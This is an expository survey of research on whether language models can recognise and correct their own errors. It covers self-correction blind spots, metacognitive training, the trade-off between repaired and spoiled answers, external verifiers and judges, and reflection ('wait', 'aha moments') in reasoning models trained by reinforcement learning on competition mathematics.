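This comparison isn't a fair test of whether Gemma favours its own answers, because its own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the planted answers cover every question, including the many it could answer. A model that knows the capital of Australia is Canberra will easily reject Sydney, but one that has just answered "Sydney" probably doesn't know the capital and would have trouble rejecting Sydney whoever suggested it. When Gemma replaced a planted answer, the new one was right 83% to 89% of the time, so in those cases it usually knew the correct answer. A caption in the paper describes the bias as specific to the model's own answers, while the main discussion attributes it to how hard the answer is to judge.

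A better test keeps the question the same and changes only whether the model can see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions about the latitudes of cities. Gemma 3 12B had to choose, for example, whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt gave Gemma advice from a made-up model and let it change its answer. Some of these prompts showed Gemma's first answer, and others replaced it with "xx".

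Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were probably chance, because the software sampled answers at random, but the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference. Advice against the first answer made the models more likely to change it, because they gave that advice more weight than it deserved.

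### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model's response to an error depends on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's reply. In one example, a user asked for the answer to 1 + 1, and Tsui inserted "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. The model ended its reply there without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the same wrong answer, the model's reply corrected the error and explained that the answer is 2.

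Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means how often the model goes on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from errors in the user's message and in its own text, and 1 if it recovers only from those in the user's message. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own text, a blind spot of 57%. Across three sets of questions, from simple sums to difficult mathematics, 14 open models without extended reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

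A lack of knowledge can't explain these failures, because the same models corrected the same mistakes elsewhere. A bias toward their own work may not explain them either. A reply to a simple sum normally ends after "The answer is 3", whereas a user's message calls for a new response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

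Training seems to cause much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several post-training datasets. The median example had none in ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

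Adding "Wait" after the error, with no extra training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also found that an internal difference between the two positions affects correction. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's internal state towards the one it has when an error is in the user's message raised recovery on school word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

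The blind spot mattered much less for mistakes that models had made naturally. When Tsui took errors that three small models had failed to correct and put them in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only about 4% to 11% of cases. Some of these failures may also have come from not looking for an error, but the models probably couldn't answer many of the questions.

The same may be true of Gemma's trivia errors. The prompt already contained its answer and an explicit instruction to check it, yet Gemma still judged 68% of its wrong answers correct. A bias towards its own answers may have contributed, but missing or false knowledge is probably the larger cause.

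### Errors that a model makes every time

Perhaps a model could learn to recognise its errors with the right training. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and the test questions came from categories it hadn't seen in training.

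At first, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with their accuracy, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers read the later predictions from the network's internal state instead of asking the model for a number. Still, the correlation improved in every model and on every dataset.

The researchers then looked at what the models had learned to predict. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. They also measured consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option over the others, whether or not it is the right one. If a question has M options and the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, then

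consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favored option is right. The model's accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On questions close to the training data, the models' predictions followed accuracy. On questions farther from it, they followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For example, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

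Arithmetic seemed to be an exception, since Qwen's predictions there had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. But the test questions, multiplications by a single digit, were very similar to arithmetic problems in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could from their past results.

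Consistency is a sensible guide for a model that is usually right, because its most consistent answers will mostly be correct. It catches errors that occur when probability is spread over several answers, but not those where probability is concentrated on a wrong answer as strongly as it would be on a right one. An outdated rule could easily cause the second kind of error, and asking the question again would probably produce the same answer.

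People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in their visual judgements follows their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also supports this account of what training does. It found that extra training made Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence better reflect its uncertainty between the answer options. More accurate reports of uncertainty help only with errors the model makes when it is uncertain.

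The models in Yax and colleagues' experiment made their predictions before they answered, so the results don't directly test the signal Gemma forms after answering. A finished answer gives a model something new to evaluate, as "Auckland" did for the person trying to remember Australia's capital. But if the model has learned that Auckland is in Australia, the answer will seem to fit.

It is also unclear whether a model can judge its own answers better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports that a model generally predicts whether its own answers are correct no better than an unrelated model does. This is consistent with the Gemma experiment, which shows that the model has a useful signal, because a second model that reads the same question and answer might judge them just as well.

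### Using these signals outside the laboratory

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small compared with the leading models of late 2026, so their endorsement rates shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Their answers were also only a few words long, while a typical chatbot reply contains many claims. A user couldn't tell which claim was wrong from a single "yes" or "no" about the whole reply.

Someone using a closed model through a website or app can ask it whether its answer is correct, but can't run a probe on it, because companies don't give these users access to the network's internal state. The user gets only the model's verdict and perhaps a stated confidence. In Gemma, both contained less information than the probe found.

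Kumaran and colleagues propose that a developer with access to the model could use a probe to decide when to make it try again. But a probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another. The probe trained on Gemma's trivia verdicts scored 0.986 on trivia but only 0.587 on the neutral MNLI cases, not much better than chance. A probe trained on MNLI transferred well, scoring 0.934 on trivia. Probes for predicting which changed answers would be right transferred poorly in both directions, so a developer would probably need to train and test a new probe for each kind of task.

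## Asking a model to look again at its answer

A user can ask a chatbot, "Are you sure?" If the model then revises its own answer without new information from tools, people or an answer key, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. Gemma's second attempt at the trivia questions was an example, and it gained 3.7 percentage points.

The usual procedure has three steps. The model answers a question, then rereads the question and its answer and writes a critique, then uses the critique to write a final answer. Some experiments combine the last two steps. Either way, the only new text is the instruction to review and what the model writes.

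### Repaired answers and spoiled ones

A second look can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. The result depends on how often each happens:

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)r − pd

Suppose a model's first-pass accuracy, p, is 0.8. When it looks again, it repairs a share r = 0.2 of its wrong answers and spoils a share d = 0.05 of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The model repairs 40 of the 200 and spoils 40 of the 800, so its accuracy is still 80%. Its repair rate is four times its spoil rate, but this doesn't raise accuracy because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

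Let p be the fraction of questions a model first answers correctly, r the fraction of its wrong answers that it corrects on review, and d the fraction of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones. Revision raises accuracy only if r/d is greater than p/(1 − p). If the model gets half its first answers right, r only needs to be larger than d. If it gets 95% right, r must be more than 19 times d. The same r and d can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy but lower a strong model's.

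*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent formula and gives measurements for 11 models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives similar counts for 29 open models. The examples below use GSM8K, the school word problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model | Questions | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Right after revision | Measured by |
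|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 92.1% | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | Zhang |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | Zhang |

When asked to look again, GPT-4 Turbo changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama 3 8B did, but its accuracy still fell. Even if it had corrected as large a share of its wrong answers as Llama did, its accuracy would have ended slightly below where it started.

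The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B looks less impressive next to the 71.0% that its predecessor scored at the first attempt. A model of that size can evidently do far better than 17.4% on these problems, so the first prompt in Zhang's experiment may have left it too little room to work out the answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the study's 82 combinations of model and task. The study included no leading commercial models.

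The wording of the review request affects both how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones, usually in the same direction. When Yang and colleagues simply asked Llama 3 8B each question again, it corrected an average of 29% of its wrong answers on three benchmarks and changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. Urging it to find errors raised these figures to 49% and 32%, while urging it to be confident lowered them to 15% and 4%. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. When encouraged more strongly to switch, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

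A developer could ask the model to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained selectors to identify these answers using features of the first response, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for a larger Qwen model on questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records aren't enough to confirm that every selector was tested on different questions from those used to tune it.

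Repeating the review doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every round corrects the same fraction r of wrong answers and spoils the same fraction d of right ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + d). With r at 0.2 and d at 0.05, that limit is 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and then 69%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 91% and then 88%. The limit reaches 100% only if the review never leads the model to abandon a right answer, so that d is zero.

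### The answer key in the loop

Early reports of self-correction were encouraging, partly because some experiments gave the model no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the software in those experiments consulted an answer key and stopped asking for revisions as soon as the model was right, so accuracy could rise but not fall.

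Huang and colleagues had models review and revise their answers, with and without an answer key to identify the wrong ones. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Without the key, it fell to 38.1% after one round of review. On a sample of GSM8K problems, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but fell to 91.5% after one round without it and 89.0% after two. An answer key helps especially on a multiple-choice test, because each answer marked wrong eliminates an option.

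The review prompt probably caused some of the drop in accuracy. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and a request to look for problems may push a model towards one of those options. Milder wording reduced accuracy less. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0% and stayed there after a second round. None of the wordings they tried improved a model's accuracy.

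Some other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write text that met a set of constraints, and the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran it, the first answers scored 53.0 and the revised ones 61.1. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

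### A program as the judge

A program can check answers reliably without an answer key if it can test them against the rules of the task. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) uses four such tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the familiar words disguised.

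GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each task. In one condition, it judged and criticised its own answers, trying again until it accepted one or reached 15 rounds. In other conditions, the answers were judged by a sound verifier, a program that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Program gives only a verdict | Program names the first error | No feedback, 15 tries, program picks |
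|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often mentioned links that weren't in the network. In Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans.

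The program's verdict seems to have mattered more than its criticism. In the test shown in the last column, GPT-4 received the original question up to 15 times, with no record of its earlier attempts, and the program kept the first correct answer. This worked about as well as feedback on most tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique makes little difference, except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

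The prompts in the main experiments didn't ask GPT-4 to reason before judging. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), tests prompts that did. GPT-4's verdicts in the Game of 24 became nearly perfect, but the whole loop still performed worse than the one with a sound verifier, and judging took 17 times as many output tokens. Results on the other tasks improved much less.

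A program that checks a colouring can run in a real product because it needs only the network and the rule, but Huang and colleagues' answer key wouldn't be available there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software. If an experiment gives a model results from hidden tests that the finished product won't have, it measures correction with help that users won't get. Even feedback that is available in the product can be incomplete, since a failing test may show a symptom but not its cause.

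### Which tasks gain in newer models

More recent models can improve their answers on some tasks without an outside judge. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games.

The largest gains were on satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause holds, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". After a review, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini. Claude corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. A model can check a proposed solution clause by clause, and a correct one will satisfy them all.

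The review prompt for SAT included an instruction to check the clauses one by one, which the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues checked that their review prompts added no new facts or constraints, but an instruction on how to work could help by itself, as it did in the experiment with the poor first prompt. They also didn't compare the review with other uses of the same computing time, such as taking a majority vote over several fresh answers.

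Revision worked very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 23.5%, but only because it had so few right answers to begin with. It changed just over half of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 19% of its wrong ones. Much of this may have been one guess replacing another.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark, on how much reasoning each kind needs and how easy its answers are to verify. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision, at 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of verification. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns what, gained 16 percentage points. Film recommendations lost 4 points, perhaps because a model has no rule to test a recommendation against.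 But questions about nested brackets gained only 3 points despite getting the highest rating for ease of verification, and questions about geometric shapes lost 2 despite needing a lot of reasoning.

A model can also change its answer for no good reason when asked to review it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 99% of the time after a review, and its score fell. Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed 38% of its clues, and its score rose.

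The format of the answer matters too. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options and had them review their answers up to five times. Free answers improved quickly in the first round or two, then levelled off or got worse as later revisions made more of them wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models kept their right answers but seldom changed wrong ones. In the formula, r and d were both high for free answers and low for multiple choice.

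The rise in spoiled answers over time suggests that r and d aren't always constant, although the theory of repeated rounds assumes they are. But other language models graded the free-form answers, so some of the changes may have come from the grading. Multiple-choice answers also aren't stable under every prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed after Huang and colleagues asked it to look for problems, whereas Rahmani and colleagues just told models to review their previous responses.

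Tasks with many possible answers and strict rules are harder still. In *Illusions of reflection*, by Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply new questions for Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing test question. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The models then explained each failure and tried again, which raised the average share of valid questions from 23% to 44%.

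Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were very common, so about 75% would have matched even if the failures had been random draws from the same mix. Models therefore repeated their mistakes more often than chance would predict, but only by about 11 percentage points. In one case, o4-mini proposed the lily-pad riddle, wrongly reasoned that it wasn't part of the test, and proposed it again after reflecting.

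This experiment was also easier than true self-correction, because other language models first picked out the failed questions, so the models being tested couldn't spoil valid ones. Simply asking them to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, so much of the improvement may have come from trying again, as in Stechly and colleagues' experiment.

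### Making the check more independent

A model reviewing its work normally reads its first answer, which can influence the review. Gemma changed its answers to questions about latitude much more often when it couldn't see what it had said before. Researchers have tried several methods to reduce this influence.

One way to have a model check its answer is Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method in which the model writes a draft, turns its claims into specific questions, answers them separately and then revises the draft. The answers are most independent of the draft if the model can't see it while answering. Stav and colleagues count the method among those that seem to help in some cases.

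In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its false claims about senators when the researchers asked about them in new sessions, but it repeated some of them. Asking in a new session keeps the earlier answer from influencing the model, but the model can still repeat a claim because of false information it has learned.

Another method works backwards from the answer. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), a model generates several candidate answers, tests each one and keeps the one with the highest score. To test a candidate, the model assumes it is true and tries to recover part of the question from it. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model would assume that the ball costs 10 cents and get a total of $1.20, which conflicts with the $1.10 in the question. This calculation is different from the subtraction that produced 10 cents, so the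 model is less likely to repeat the mistake.

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, put the check before the solution. Their prompt supplies a candidate answer, which can be random, and tells the model to verify it and then solve the problem. To check whether the ball costs $1, a model would have to add $1 and $2, which would give it the relationship it needs to solve the problem. It also would not yet have committed to an answer of its own. The method consistently beat ordinary step-by-step prompting across a range of models and benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it helped Gemini 3 Pro Preview reach 94.9% and removed about 30% of its errors. The gain was only about two percentage points because the model already made so few errors.

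A developer can also use a second model as the judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine benchmarks. They define a judge's value as

verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

Verifier gain estimates how much a model would improve if it kept producing new answers until the judge accepted one. Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers would have a verifier gain of about 6 points, since 82% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.5% of all its answers. Its real gain would probably be smaller, because on many questions it would keep giving the same wrong answer.

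Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from having a model in another family judge them. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept errors from their own family.

Part of the difference may also arise because a strong model's answers are mostly right, which leaves a judge little to filter out, while the other families it judges include weaker models with more errors to catch. Some strong models had also learned in training to check their answers as they reason, so a separate check may have repeated that work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

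Using several copies of one model adds less independence. In multi-agent debate, copies criticise each other's answers before settling on one. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where debate using nine responses scored 83.0% and a simple majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

Even a judge from a different model family needs other evidence to be an external check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a critique from another model call is still an inference from much the same record. If a bug report is misleading, a second model that reads it may well misunderstand the bug in the same way.

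### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For some problems this is a mathematical fact, or close to one. A SAT problem with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments, and no known method avoids a very long search on the hardest large problems, but checking one assignment only requires reading through the clauses. Sudoku and graph colouring are also easier to check than to solve.

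Lu and colleagues' results partly follow this division. Judges helped most on SAT, sudoku and mathematics problems, and less on common-sense, social science and specialist science questions, where judging an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. They also helped less on matrix multiplication, where the obvious way to check a result is to do the multiplication again.

Still, a short check helps only if the model can carry it out. Graph colouring is as easy to check as SAT, but GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong. The clearest case is Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 97% in a version with disguised words, even though plans in both take the same number of steps to check. Stechly and colleagues argue that the mathematical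 difficulty of a task should have little effect on how well a language model does if the model mostly works by something like retrieval.

The newer SAT results fit poorly with that as a general rule, because models gained most where checking was easy and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The models in that study were newer than GPT-4 and were instructed to work through every clause. Either difference could explain why the advantage appeared.

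Some answers to the same question are easier to check than others. When GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, one multiplication was enough to refute it. Had it answered "Yes, 9677 is prime", the simplest check would have been to try dividing 9677 by all 25 primes below 100.

Checking an isolated fact may be no easier than producing it. A model that knows Adam Kalai's birthday can confirm or reject a proposed date, but it could also have given the right date itself. Without that knowledge, it can reject little beyond impossible dates such as 31 February. Answering the question separately, working backwards or verifying first doesn't supply the missing date. A second model might have learned it, but otherwise someone has to look it up.

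## Competition mathematics and models trained to check as they reason

An ordinary chatbot checks its work only when a user asks, but developers can train a model to do so unprompted. Competition mathematics has been the main testing ground for this training because the problems take many steps and a program can mark the answers. Every answer on the AIME, for instance, is a whole number from 0 to 999.

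### How a reward for right answers can produce checking

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes the reasoning model R1 and an experimental forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, skipping the usual first step of training the model to imitate worked examples. A program rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

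The model attempted each question 16 times. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 of them are right. The correctness rewards average 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If attempts in which the model rechecks a step are right more often than the others, rechecking will become more common, even though it isn't directly rewarded.

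During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew steadily longer. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink without anyone teaching it how.

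### The dispute over the "aha moment"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 competition problems and found that it wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did this more often, so the training had strengthened a behaviour already present in the base model.

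They also tested whether reflection helped. They sampled 100 responses to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still have helped, because a model may be more likely to re-examine its work on attempts that have already gone wrong.

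The growing length of the responses is also weaker evidence of more careful thought than it seems, because some of it may come from the training formula. GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to training by its length in tokens. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of one with 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. R1-Zero's wrong responses were much longer on average than its right ones, though Liu and colleagues point out that hard questions also tend to need longer responses.

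In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word only four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Other phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word when developers fine-tuned them on written-out reasoning.

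Once a model uses the word "wait", reinforcement learning can make it more frequent or remove it. In OLMo-3, an open model, "wait" was rare until the developers added written-out reasoning to the training text. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13 uses per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. During that training, the model stopped using the word and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

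These are counts of the word "wait", and a model can recheck a step without writing it. Still, the word was more common after an error when the researchers gave OLMo-3 the opening of a solution, with or without an arithmetic error, and let it continue. After reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. The trained model caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. If one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of its "waits" would follow one.

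### What happens after the first candidate answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this kind of checking achieves once a model has an answer. They ran eight open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition problems. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions: 32 for each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, four for each of 83 problems from AMC (an easier American contest), and one for each of the 675 problems in Olympiad Bench and the 500 in MATH-500.

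A separate language model marked every line that stated a candidate for the final answer. Everything after the first candidate counted as reflection, and a program compared each candidate with the one before it. A confirmatory reflection leaves the answer unchanged, while a corrective one replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The averages in the paper's appendix give a somewhat lower token range, about 15% to 41%.) The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution on the easier MATH-500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

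Training on long, reflective solutions makes models better, even though reflection seems to change little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting the reasoning off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, and letting the original model write a final answer from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection had room for only about half as many problems as the set with the least.

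They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. When the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for 0.3. When the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from corrections.

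Examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves either. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training solutions in which the model that wrote them had fixed a wrong answer. After a wrong candidate answer, Llama's chance of getting the next one right was 5.0% when it was trained on no such examples and 5.3% when it was trained only on them. Similarly, reinforcement learning improved one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points but the contribution of its reflections by only 0.1 points.

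Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions help because they show a model several ways to approach the same problem. If so, reflection in training text can be useful even when it does little in the trained model's own solutions.

### Would a perfect check look any different?

It is tempting to conclude that these models only pretend to check. But a sound check of mostly right answers will mostly confirm them.

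Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gives six candidate answers to each, a first answer and five reflections, for 500 reflections in total. Its first answer is right on 90 problems, its checking is perfect, and it replaces every wrong answer at the first opportunity. Ten reflections (2%) will correct a wrong answer, and the other 490 (98%) will confirm a right one. These shares are close to what Kang and colleagues observed, even though the example assumes perfect checking.

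The share of wrong first answers that a model repairs is more revealing. The paper doesn't give this directly, but its appendix lists the accuracy of first and final answers on each benchmark, which is enough to work out a net figure:

net share repaired = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100% − first accuracy)

The figure is net, so each right answer that the model changes to a wrong one cancels out one correction. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1 and the largest model in the study.

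| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B: first → final | Net share repaired | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first → final | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | −17% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |

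On MATH-500, both models appear to have repaired two-thirds of their wrong first answers, which an empty check could not do. On AIME 2024, they repaired almost none on balance. The loss on AMC is only about two solutions out of 332, though it looks large. The other six models had repair rates of roughly 30% to 50% on MATH-500 and between −3% and 9% on AIME 2024.

A likely reason for the difference is that errors on easy problems are more often slips, which a model can fix because it is able to solve such problems. If a problem is beyond the model, rechecking the solution won't supply the missing idea.

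The figures for MATH-500 may be too high, however. Human reviewers found mistakes in about 6% of the 426 extracted candidates they checked. By the program's count, only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so extraction mistakes could account for a good part of these apparent errors. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer, a solution that was right all along would look like a repair.

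Kang and colleagues provide a second estimate from an early-stopping experiment. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at that point. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4% on MATH-500, so further reflection would have repaired a net 54% or so of the errors. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.9%, which gives 19%. That is much more than the 2% in the table, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had a real answer. Both methods still show that reflection repairs a much larger share of errors on the easier problems.

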